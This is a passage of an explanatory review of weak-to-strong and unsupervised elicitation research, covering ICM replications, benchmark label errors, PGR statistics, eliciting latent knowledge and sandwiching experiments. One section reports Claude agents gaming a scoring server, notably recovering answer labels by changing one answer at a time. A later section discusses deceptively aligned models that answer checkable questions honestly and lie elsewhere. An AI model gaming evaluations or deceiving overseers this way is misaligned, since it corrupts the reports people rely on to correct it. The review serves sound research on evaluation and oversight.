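Later experiments suggest that much of ICM's success came from the choice of tasks. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared ICM with methods that need much less compute, using the same datasets. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between its accuracy with no examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. The examples presumably helped by showing the model what kind of answer to give. On GSM8K and Alpaca, training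 on the model's own first guesses, after removing contradictions, almost matched training on correct labels.

The blog result also looks less impressive in this comparison. Wen and colleagues reported about 65% accuracy for the model with no examples and 80% with correct labels, a 15-point gap. Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% and 78%, a gap of only 3 points. They are not sure why the gaps differ, but it may partly be because the original prompts ended with an extra space, which can cause problems for Llama models. The model still beats the annotators, but ICM adds very little to its accuracy.

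Part of ICM's score on TruthfulQA may come from leakage, because the contradiction rule may have given away some of the answers. For some questions, the algorithm could effectively infer from the rule that several different answers were either all true or all false. For example, the answers might name different cities as the largest in Europe that doesn't host a national government. Only one city can be the largest, so all of these answers must be false. Recognising one obviously wrong answer would also be enough to label the rest false.

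The amount of training data also matters. Correct labels raised accuracy by about another 10 points when Shrivastava and colleagues used the full GSM8K and Alpaca training sets, which are more than ten times larger than those in the original experiments. The simple methods gained much less, and most gained nothing. The researchers didn't test ICM at this size. In a note added to the online announcement of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, its author writes that follow-up work had made them more doubtful that mutual predictability was essential.

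In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) then built datasets where the truth was harder to find. They tested several methods that prompt a model or read its activations, including repeated self-labelling, which is similar to ICM but needs less compute. They did not test ICM itself or any method that finetunes the model.

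- **A more noticeable pattern than truth.** When each mathematics prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.
- **Unbalanced data.** The researchers trained methods to separate safe computer commands from malicious ones, using data in which at least 99% of the commands were safe. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no method that relied on these unlabelled data scored above 0.75. A probe trained on correct labels for a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, scored 0.87 with the larger of two models but only 0.67 with the smaller one.
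- **Questions without a right answer.** The methods were about as confident in their verdicts on political opinions as in their verdicts on mathematics.

Combining several methods helped in some cases but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, because people would use these methods when they had no correct answers to test them against.

Shrivastava and colleagues met this problem when they tried to reproduce ICM with its published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labelled all 256 examples. They could have reported a good result by stopping at the peak, but finding the peak required the correct labels, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

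## How clean is the ground truth, and can it leak into the experiment?

Scoring a learner against the truth requires a correct answer key that doesn't influence the learner before the final test. In practice, answer keys contain errors, and researchers often see the scores while still deciding how to train. The ICM run that peaked at 75% shows the second problem, because finding where to stop required the correct labels.

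### Where the answers come from

The experiments described so far take their ground truth from six kinds of source, and each has its own weaknesses:

| Source | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact algorithm | The shortest path between two points | The program has a bug, or the task is too simple to represent the real problem |
| Game engine | Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning | The estimate is imperfect, and skill against an engine may differ from skill against people |
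| Executed tests | Running a program to see whether it works | The tests reject correct programs or pass faulty ones |
| Expert labels | The class of a photograph | The expert makes a mistake, or the photograph fits two classes |
| Self-reports | A blogger's stated gender | People misreport, and nobody can check |
| Another model's scores | A gold reward model, or GPT-4o as judge | The model favours some wrong answers |

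It matters whether the answer key's errors match the learner's. A bug in a shortest-path program is probably unrelated to what is hard for a neural network. A language model used as a judge was trained on much of the same text as the student, so it may mark the student's errors as correct and score it too highly.

Some questions, such as whether a comment is rude, have no true answer independent of the procedure used to settle them. For these questions, *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) defines the correct label as the one a specified expert review process would assign. A learner's score then measures only its agreement with that process.

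### Errors in standard test sets

Research on noisy labels long focused on training data and usually treated test labels as correct. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked ten widely used datasets. An algorithm flagged labels that contradicted a trained model's predictions. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them for the two largest datasets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers accepted it, and about half of the flagged labels were wrong by this standard.

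| Dataset | Contents | Labels estimated to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs in 10 classes | 0.54% |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 2.9% |
| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 classes | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs in 100 classes | 5.9% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.1% |

The average over all ten was 3.3%, which is a minimum because the workers saw only flagged examples. When experts reviewed a sample of ImageNet pictures that the algorithm had not flagged, they found a problem with 16% of the labels, which would bring the total for ImageNet to nearly 20%. More than half of those extra problems were pictures that fit two labels, so the higher figure reflects ambiguity more than plain mistakes.

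Even a low error rate in the ground truth matters when the learner also makes few errors. In the film-review experiment by Lang and colleagues, the student was marked wrong on 4% of the negative reviews that the rule had labelled. If about 3% of IMDb's labels are wrong, the student may have been right in many of those cases.

Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged. But on just the pictures whose labels the workers had corrected, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network, fell from first place to 29th, while ResNet-18, a much smaller one, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks had learned the systematic errors in the original labels, which helped them because the test labels contained the same errors. The way the pictures were selected may also explain part of the reversal, because the algorithm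 used a ResNet-50's predictions both to flag labels and to propose corrections, which may have favoured similar networks.

### How a wrong key changes the score

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the key is wrong on 50 of them. A student that answers every question correctly will score 95%, because the key marks 50 of its right answers as wrong.

For a less accurate student, some errors in the key work in its favour, since a wrong answer matches a wrong key. If the student's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, then

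measured score = 0.95 × true accuracy + 0.05 × (1 − true accuracy) = 0.05 + 0.9 × true accuracy

Every score moves closer to 50%, but PGR stays the same because subtracting one score from another removes the 0.05, and the division cancels the 0.9.

PGR does change if a model has learned the key's errors. This is most likely for the ceiling model, which trains on labels from the same source as the key. In the extreme case, it repeats every one of those errors:

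| | True accuracy | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 70% | 68% |
| Student | 100% | 95% |
| Ceiling model | 95% | 100% |

The measured PGR is (95 − 68) ÷ (100 − 68) = 0.84, so the student seems to fall short of the ceiling. With a correct key, its PGR would be (100 − 70) ÷ (95 − 70) = 1.2.

A model that gives only correct answers can't score above 95% on this test. A higher score would suggest that the model has learned the answer key's errors or has seen the key.

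### The audits of 2026

Recent audits of harder benchmarks found much higher error rates. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems from real projects, in which a model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Three experts reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently.

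The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. Many tests required details the problem description didn't mention. One required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used another name failed. Other tests checked for features missing from the description.

The faulty problems make up about 16% of the full set. If nobody could solve them from the description alone, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. But GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter from a later version of the software. The tests required that parameter, although the description did not. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could recall details of some problems or their official solutions.

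This audit covered only problems that a model often failed, so it was suited to finding tests that were too strict but unlikely to find ones that were too lenient.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public problems are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 27.4%, while software engineers counted 34.1%. The faults included lenient tests, which pass incomplete solutions, and the engineers named these as the main fault in 9.4% of the problems. The best models passed 80.3% of all the problems, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. The engineers reviewed only the 286 problems that an automated filter had flagged, so the rest may contain further faults.

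Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, but in May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version released in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The website systems-analysis.ru lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, out of 350. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the correction while rankings stayed broadly similar.

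These benchmarks test finished models, but experiments on flawed training data use the same kinds of answer key. Correct keys seem to get harder to write as the questions get harder, which is a problem for research that is ultimately about questions people can't answer reliably. The stable rankings on ImageNet and FrontierMath are some reassurance if the aim is only to find which of two models is better, but they help less with PGR, which depends on the size of the differences between scores.

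### Leakage through the choice of method

Even perfect ground truth can make results misleading if researchers use it to make decisions about training. The simplest case is *early stopping*. A student may start copying its supervisor's mistakes partway through training, so its score depends on when training ends. Researchers can use the ground truth to pick the best moment to stop, but people supervising a system on questions they can't answer would have to choose without it.

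Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the best ground-truth score raised PGR on the language tasks by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. PGR was also about 10 points higher than when stopping according to the weak labels, which is a legitimate method. In reward modelling, the gain over training to the end was about 5 points. Combining ground-truth stopping with generative finetuning raised reward-modelling PGR to between 30% and 40%, up from the usual 10%.

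Burns and colleagues call this kind of stopping cheating. For their main results, they used the weak labels to decide when to stop training on the language tasks, and trained for a fixed amount on chess and reward modelling. They acknowledge that they scored students against the ground truth many times while developing their methods. To limit the effect, they held out their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks throughout the project. They adjusted the settings only on smaller models and eight of the 22 language datasets.

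These precautions don't remove every influence of the ground truth. The confidence loss gave the best results on language tasks, bootstrapping in chess, and generative finetuning in reward modelling. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that no method worked everywhere, but someone without correct answers would not know which one to use.

Preparing the data can also leak information about the correct labels. The researchers used those labels to balance the "yes" and "no" answers in the language tasks, then assumed in the confidence loss that half the answers were "yes". This assumption usually made little difference, but in a few cases it improved the results significantly.

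Choosing the best of many attempts inflates a score even when all of them are equally good. Suppose a researcher trains 20 students whose test scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. The best will score about 1.9 points above the average. If the supervisor and the ceiling are 10 points apart, reporting only that student adds about 0.19 to PGR.

### What else could the clean examples do?

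Researchers could reply that a real project would have at least a few correct labels, enough to choose a stopping point or compare methods. But then the project could also train on those labels.

Zhu and colleagues made this comparison for earlier methods of learning from weak labels in *Weaker Than You Think* (2023). They found that these methods relied heavily on clean validation examples. When the researchers trained on those examples instead, the more elaborate methods lost most of their advantage, even with only five examples per class.

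A method that uses 500 correct labels to choose its settings should therefore be compared with a student trained on the weak labels and then on those 500 correct ones. If that student does as well, the experiment is evidence only that correct labels are useful. The comparison is fair only when the clean examples resemble the test. If people can check only easy questions, training on those questions may help little, as with the chess models that trained on easy puzzles and did not improve on the hardest ones.

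### Problems with PGR

The next table shows how quickly PGR becomes unreliable as the gap between supervisor and ceiling shrinks. It assumes that the true PGR is 0.5 and that each of the three scores has an independent standard error of half a point, which is roughly what a test of 10,000 questions would give:

| Gap between supervisor and ceiling | Approximate 95% range for the measured PGR |
|---|---|
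| 20 points | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| 10 points | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| 4 points | 0.19 to 0.81 |
| 2 points | −0.1 to 1.1 |

Testing all three models on the same questions usually narrows these ranges, because the models' scores tend to rise and fall together. But a gap of about four points, as in the product-review experiments by Jeon and colleagues, is still too small to distinguish methods with similar PGRs unless the scores are very precise.

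Small gaps can also distort an average PGR. Suppose a student gains 10 points on a dataset where the gap is 20, and 3 points on another where the gap is 1. Its PGRs are 0.5 and 3, which average 1.75. Dividing the total points gained by the total gap gives 13 ÷ 21 = 0.62. Burns and colleagues reported the median over their language tasks, which is less sensitive to such extremes.

A higher PGR doesn't always mean a better student. In a test on ImageNet, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to supervise two stronger models:

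| Student | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

The second student has the lower PGR but is 3.5 points more accurate, and it scores slightly above the first model's ceiling. PGR is therefore the wrong number for choosing between models.

The ceiling can also be too low, which makes every method look better. This happened in the ICM experiments on Alpaca, where the "ceiling" model's training labels were less reliable than the key. Too little training data also lowers the ceiling, so the simple methods almost matched it on small parts of GSM8K and Alpaca but fell well short of it on the full training sets.

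### When AI agents search for a higher score

In the project where copies of Claude searched for weak-to-strong methods, PGR itself became the target. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and the student a newer Qwen model with four billion. The agents searched for a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. They had no correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR in return.

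Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set. The agents' best PGR, 0.97, is therefore the highest score from a long search on the same test questions. The human researchers who reached 0.23 presumably made far fewer attempts.

The agents' methods were mostly understandable. One, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, using features such as the supervisor's confidence and the strong model's preference between the two replies. It trains the student on these probabilities, then uses the student's predictions to improve the estimates. Another, with a PGR of 0.93, rewards the student for giving confident answers that stay the same when the two replies are swapped.

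The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could ignore the supervisor.
- On programming problems, they wrote tests and ran the code. They also grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them, then worked out which groups were more often correct.
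- They trained the same method from many random starting points, kept the student with the best test score, and used it to train the next one.
- They extracted correct labels from the server by changing one answer at a time.

The last trick was to change one answer at a time and see how the score moved. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a 10-point gap between supervisor and ceiling. Changing one answer changes accuracy by 0.1 points and PGR by 0.01. PGR rises if the new answer is right and falls if the old one was. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about, which could have raised PGR by at most 0.05 in this example. With enough submissions, they could have recovered the whole answer key.

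Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers changed the environment to prevent them. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries, so the tricks do not invalidate the main result, though this depends on people recognising them.

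The methods' results on new tasks are better evidence. The researchers applied two of the best methods from the preference data to mathematics and programming, allowing changes only to the settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, about twice the best human-tuned result there. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on programming, where the strong model's initial guesses, which the method relied on, were much less accurate.

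Harder or less familiar questions of the same type did not expose the shortcuts. In mathematics and programming, methods that exploited patterns in the dataset also did well on the test set meant to differ from the training data.

The trial that gave no clear gain on a full-sized Anthropic model used Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-estimating method with a PGR of 0.78. They attribute the weak result to how they measured the strong model's preferences, which gave too faint a signal to correct many labels. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the best method would work at that scale.

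In a later project, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks of common alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy. Such a search could exploit flaws in the benchmarks in the same way.

### A protocol for a cleaner experiment

Most of these problems have practical remedies, provided the researchers plan for them before they train anything:

1. Divide the data into separate parts for training the supervisor, training the student, developing the method and running the final test. Keep related questions in the same part.
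2. Hold out at least one whole task from a different field, and the largest model. Do not adjust the method after seeing their results.
3. Choose the stopping point and all other settings using the weak labels, or using a fixed number of correct labels that the report counts as part of the method's cost.
4. Score the final test once. If AI agents do the research, keep this test off any server they can query.
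5. Ask experts to recheck a random sample of the key.

The sample in the last step must include questions where the student and the key agree. Suppose they agree on 800 out of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 200. Experts recheck half of the disagreements and find the key wrong in 30 cases, which implies about 60 in total. They also recheck 5% of the agreements and find one case where both are wrong, which implies about 20 in total. The student's estimated accuracy is then (800 − 20 + 60) ÷ 1,000 = 84%, up from a measured 80%. If the experts had rechecked only disagreements, every correction would have raised the student's score, and the estimate would have been 86%.

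One error is too few for a precise estimate, so a real study would recheck more of the agreements. Chew and Williams use the same kind of weighting in a more general method that combines many ordinary human labels with fewer expert ones. Their method requires every labelled example to have a known, non-zero chance of expert review. In their experiments, adding the ordinary labels reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert labels alone, as long as the ordinary labels were informative.

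The choice of baselines determines what an improvement can mean:

| Baseline | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| The student before finetuning, with a good prompt | The student already had the ability and could already use it |
| Ordinary finetuning on the weak labels | The new method adds nothing |
| Training with random labels or rewards | The gain has nothing to do with the content of the training signal |
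| Training on the clean validation examples as well | The method's advantage comes from a few correct labels |
| A ceiling model with equally careful tuning and enough data | The gap looks small only because the ceiling is too low |

Researchers should publish the supervisor's, student's and ceiling's scores, with their uncertainties, alongside any PGR. They should also report how many methods they tried, how often they consulted the ground truth, how many correct labels they used, and how many errors they estimate the ground truth contains. When the gap between supervisor and ceiling is only a few points, the student's gain in points is more informative than PGR.

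## Do these experiments tell us about systems beyond human ability?

Suppose an experiment follows that protocol, and a student trained on a weak model's labels is still far more accurate than its supervisor. To apply the result to systems beyond human ability, researchers have to infer that because the method recovered answers they had hidden, a later system trained the same way on human data will give correct answers that nobody has. In that later case, the errors come from people instead of a weak model, and the questions have no answer key.

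Burns and colleagues call a setup analogous if its results don't depend on assumptions that will stop being true for superhuman models. They name two ways their own setup falls short. Future models may imitate human mistakes more easily than today's student models imitate a small model's mistakes, and the knowledge in future models may be harder to bring out. Either difference could make the current results too optimistic.

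### A model that reports what people would say

A model that has read enough human writing can predict how people answer questions, including the ones they get wrong. If developers train it on human labels, it can fit those labels by giving true answers or by predicting what a labeller would say. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem using a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program searches for actions whose predicted results look good, but some actions tamper with the cameras so that the picture looks fine whatever has happened.

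Their main example is a vault containing a diamond. A thief might take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera. To predict every detail of the video accurately, the model may have to represent the photograph. Its internal state would then contain the information that the diamond is gone, even though the predicted video appears to show a diamond.

To extract that information, developers could train a second component, the *reporter*, to read the model's internal state and answer questions about the diamond. They would train it on cases where people know the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would fit those cases. A *direct translator* reports what the internal state implies, and a *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would conclude.

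| What happened | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | A diamond | Safe | Safe |
| A thief took it in full view | An empty stand | Gone | Gone |
| A thief took it and left a photograph | A diamond | Gone | Safe |

Training on cases like the first two can't distinguish between the two reporters, and adding cases like the third favours the wrong one. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and a photograph fools them in 200. The direct translator's answers differ from the labels in those 200 cases, while the human simulator's answers match every label, so training that rewards agreement with the labels favours the simulator.

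Changing what training rewards may not help. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a person would give the same best guess whenever the video doesn't settle a question, while the true answer changes from case to case. But a reporter can earn this reward without becoming more accurate, by using the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations consistent with the video. Where simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, this trick is too, so a preference for simple reporters would not exclude it.

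The argument establishes that a network could fit the training data by becoming a human simulator, but not that it would. The best evidence that it wouldn't is that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found the same trend in the probabilities that students gave to the supervisor's labels, not just in their final answers. They also cite earlier experiments in which networks had surprising difficulty matching another network's predictions, even with enough capacity to do so.

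This trend may reverse when the supervisors are human. Nobody had trained the students to predict the output of small language models, so their supervisors' mistakes were unfamiliar. Human mistakes are common in the text that language models learn from, and larger models predict that text better, so larger students could copy human mistakes more easily. When Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by stating the supervisor's answer in every question, the student's advantage almost disappeared. Human mistakes are probably somewhere between these two cases in how easy they are to copy, but neither experiment shows where.

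A model's familiarity with human mistakes might also help. If the model represents what is true separately from what people believe, a training method may be able to select the truth. The "quirky" models described earlier kept much of the information needed for the right answer even when they gave Bob's wrong answer. However, most of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested became less accurate when a prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the solutions. A method may therefore pick out someone's opinion even when the model also represents the truth.

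### Have the models already read the answers?

The students in most of these experiments learned from text written by people who could do the tasks. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that their models had read simple science questions much like those in one of their test sets. They call this *pretraining leakage*. A superhuman system might instead acquire an ability through reinforcement learning, or by finding patterns nobody has described. It would then have no examples of people using the ability, which could make the ability harder to elicit.

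The researchers suspect that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning. A prompt may work especially well when the model has seen similar text, and nobody has written text that demonstrates a superhuman ability. This is one reason they focused on finetuning.

The researchers ran the ImageNet experiment described earlier, with AlexNet as the supervisor, to test students that had never seen the answers. The students used DINO models, which learn without class labels by being trained to give similar outputs for different versions of the same picture. AlexNet labelled 40,000 ImageNet pictures, and the researchers used its labels to train a linear classifier on each DINO model's representations. They then tested the students on another 10,000 pictures.

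AlexNet, the supervisor, had an accuracy of 56.6%. The ResNet-50 student beat it by about 4 points (a PGR of 0.58) and the ViT-B/8 student by about 8 (a PGR of 0.42). A student can therefore clearly beat its supervisor without having seen the answers in pretraining.

However, the test also made copying harder. The researchers kept the DINO models fixed and trained only a linear layer, so the students could not develop new features for predicting AlexNet's mistakes. DINO had also learned from ImageNet's pictures, without their labels, but people had still chosen those pictures to represent particular classes. Most importantly, people can recognise these objects, so the test shows that labels can bring out an ability the model was never taught, but not that they can bring out one that people lack.

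Yao and colleagues experimented on saved copies of language models and found that students beat their supervisors only after enough pretraining. But the later copies had both better representations and more exposure to human answers. Either could explain the improvement, so these experiments also leave the question open.

Their theory suggests that if nobody had written the answers down, the most prominent pattern in the student's pretraining data would have to be close enough to the intended concept. In one simulation, a student that started about 84 degrees away from the right direction never beat its supervisor, while students that started within about 46 degrees did so quickly. With much longer training, their errors drifted back towards the supervisor's level. The mathematical guarantee covers only students that start much closer, with a limit between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees in the three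 examples they calculate. The theory doesn't ensure that the most prominent pattern would be that close to a concept beyond human understanding.

Awano and Suzuki make an even more favourable assumption. Their theory requires a supervisor whose network points almost exactly in the right direction, as well as a student that has already narrowed the search. The supervisor's remaining error limits the accuracy the theory can guarantee for the student. This is a reasonable model of a small specialist teaching a larger generalist, but people judging a program they don't understand may be much further from the right answer.

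The desired concept must also exist in the model in a form that people would endorse. Burns and colleagues list this among the assumptions behind their plan for aligning superhuman systems. A model might accurately represent which programs will crash but have no single concept that matches what people mean by "safe", and weak labels could not bring out a concept the model lacks.

### What about questions without an answer key?

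Researchers can only run these experiments on questions whose answers they can obtain. These questions tend to be short and have one clearly correct answer, and they may also be easier for models to learn. If a method recovered 80% of the gap on questions with answer keys and 20% on questions without them, the experiments would still show 80%, even if researchers added more tasks.

Researchers can, however, check whether performance falls as questions get harder by training a model on correct answers to easy questions and testing it on difficult ones. This imitates a future in which people label only the questions they can answer. The chess models described earlier did no better on the hardest puzzles after training on easy ones, but Burns and colleagues got more encouraging results on language tasks.

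In one test, researchers measured a question's difficulty by the size of the smallest model that answered it reliably. They trained models only on questions below a chosen difficulty, keeping the number of examples the same, and tested them on questions of all difficulties. Accuracy generally rose when the training set included harder questions, so easy questions alone did not bring out everything the models could do. Large models trained on easy questions still often performed well.

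In another, they had GPT-4 compare pairs of questions to rank them by difficulty. Strong models trained on the easiest 30% or 50% did well on the harder questions. But GPT-4's rankings matched other measures of difficulty more closely on mathematics than on some language tasks, and it tended to rate longer questions as harder. If the ranking was noisy, the "easy" training set contained some hard questions, which would make the result look better than it was.

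A few tasks avoid part of the selection problem because the correct answers come from a source other than human judgement. In the blog-post task described earlier, for instance, annotators did only slightly better than guessing, but the bloggers had stated their own gender. Such tasks let researchers study questions people answer badly, but they don't show how a model would do on questions that have no recorded answer.

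### Averages and worst cases

A high average score can hide rare but serious failures. Suppose a model reviews 100,000 changes to a program and is right about 99.9% of them. The 100 mistakes might all be harmless, or they might include approving a change that gives an attacker control of the system. PGR counts both kinds of mistake equally.

A test can also miss rare mistakes. If a model makes no mistakes of a particular kind on *n* randomly chosen questions, the upper 95% confidence limit on how often it makes them is about 3 ÷ *n*. With 5,000 questions, the size of the chess test, that limit is 0.06%, which would still allow 60 such mistakes in 100,000 decisions. The limit applies only to questions like those in the test, so it no longer holds if an attacker, or another AI system in training, searches for inputs that the model misjudges.

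Christiano and colleagues instead look for a method that would work even in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they find a single plausible counterexample. A method could do well in most experiments and still fail this standard, but a counterexample on paper doesn't show how often a real network would fail.

The appropriate standard depends on how people would use the model. Burns and colleagues describe two extremes. A developer might use the elicited knowledge as a reward model and train another system against it, in which case training would push that system toward the reward model's mistakes. Or people might question the model by hand and use its answers to help build a better method. High average accuracy is much more useful in the second case, because people can compare the answers with other evidence before acting on them.

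Their experiments on reward models measured only how accurately the students predicted preferences. They did not train another model against the students, which they list as future work. The earlier results on overoptimisation suggest that the students could do much worse in such a test.

### What if the model behaves differently when tested?

The experiments give the students no motive to hide what they know. Burns and colleagues explicitly assume that future pretrained models will be very capable but lack long-term goals, and so will not be *deceptively aligned*. A deceptively aligned model behaves as its developers want during training so that it can pursue a different goal later.

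If such a model could recognise questions that people can check, it could answer those correctly and give false answers to the rest. It would get a perfect score on a held-out test, because every question in the test has an answer key. Separating the training and test data more carefully would not reveal the problem.

Researchers can instead design experiments that give a model a motive to mislead. In *debate*, one model argues for a correct answer, another argues for a wrong one, and a person judges which is right. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that this gives even a normally helpful model an incentive to present misleading evidence. The judge therefore faces a harder and more realistic task than someone working with a cooperative assistant.

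A planted motive is still an imperfect substitute for a model's own. In a debate, the judge knows that one side is arguing for a wrong answer. In the "quirky" model experiments, the researchers knew that Bob's name triggered the errors. A model with its own goal might mislead people only occasionally, on questions where they had no reason to suspect it.

### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed a design that uses people instead of small models as the weak supervisors. She called it *sandwiching* because the model knows more about the task than a group of non-experts but less than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get the model to perform as well as it can, without help from the experts. The experts judge the result only at the end.

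For example, people who can't program might try to train a model to write code as well as it would if software engineers had trained it. If they succeed, they have found a way to supervise a model that programs better than they do, and the engineers can confirm it. The aim is to develop methods reliable enough that people could later use them without experts.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which people could talk to a model but not train it. Existing answer keys took the place of the experts. The model was a 52-billion-parameter assistant from Anthropic, and there were two tasks:

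- **MMLU** consists of multiple-choice questions, mostly from practice exams, on subjects that often require specialist knowledge.
- **QuALITY** asks questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Reading one normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes per question.

Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and then 100 others without the model or web search. The researchers also tested the model by itself in several ways. In the strongest test, it wrote out its reasoning 20 times and gave the answer from the version that a reward model rated highest.

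| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone, on average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Vote among four people alone | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model, on average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote among four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

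The votes gave more weight to participants who were more confident. With the model's help, an average participant beat both their unaided score and the model's best score. If the unaided participant counts as the supervisor and the expert estimate as the ceiling, the PGR is about 0.55 on MMLU and 0.63 on QuALITY. The MMLU figure is less certain because its 90% ceiling is a guess about how a committee of experts would do.

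The samples were also small. An average based on 100 questions has a standard error of up to about four points, so the ten-point lead over the model on MMLU is convincing but imprecise. The researchers excluded one person from each task for doing too well alone. Those two scored 84% and 89%, higher than the model, so they were not the non-experts the design requires. Including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that excluding them made it harder to notice cases where the model didn't help.

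Participants learned to look for inconsistencies instead of accepting what the model told them. On MMLU, they asked about each option separately and restarted the conversation between questions, so the model's earlier answers could not influence later ones. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation and looked for it in the story. Small models that label data in the usual weak-to-strong design have no comparable way to question the student.

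These strategies didn't catch every mistake. When the combined vote had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right on only 81% of 84 MMLU answers and 88% of 89 QuALITY answers. Participants sometimes believed the model's false claims because the claims sounded plausible and the participants didn't know enough to check them.

The experiment was also easier than real oversight because participants saw the correct answer after each question. They could find out which strategies worked, whereas people supervising a superhuman system could not. This feedback probably didn't help them much on later questions, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work. But it meant they did not have to decide, without any answers, whether a method was reliable enough to use.

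Sandwiching directly addresses the objection about imitation if the model is also trained on the non-experts' labels, because those labels contain real human mistakes. Bowman and colleagues left out that training step. The other problems remain, because the experts' knowledge may be in the model's pretraining text and somebody must still be able to score the task.

### Sandwiching without people, and later versions

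Experiments with people can take weeks to set up, so Bowman suggested in 2022 that a weaker language model could play the non-expert in some of them. For example, a small model might judge a debate between two larger ones, or a model that can read only short passages might question one that has read a whole book. Such tests could take only hours, so researchers could use them to discard bad ideas before recruiting participants.

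If a small model replaces the human, and both it and the large model are versions of the same helpful assistant, the small one can get the answer from the large one and accept it. This would produce a good score without testing oversight. Bowman concluded that researchers may need to add a conflict deliberately, as debate does. Like the usual weak-to-strong design, this version also lacks the human mistakes that make sandwiching valuable.

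Some later experiments use parts of the same design. In the 2025 study by Ye and colleagues, the training data contained real mistakes made by hurried workers, but another model judged the results. The blog-post task had an independent answer key, but its annotators did not guide the model. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues instead took questions with known answers and added features that hard questions might have. This showed which features caused a method to fail, but they had to guess which ones would matter for superhuman systems.

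### Is a failure more informative than a success?

Most of the objections suggest that today's experiments are too easy. If every difference that matters makes an experiment easier than the real case, a failure is more informative than a success, because a method that can't cope with the easy version presumably won't cope with the hard one. This reasoning doesn't hold if any of those differences makes the experiment harder.

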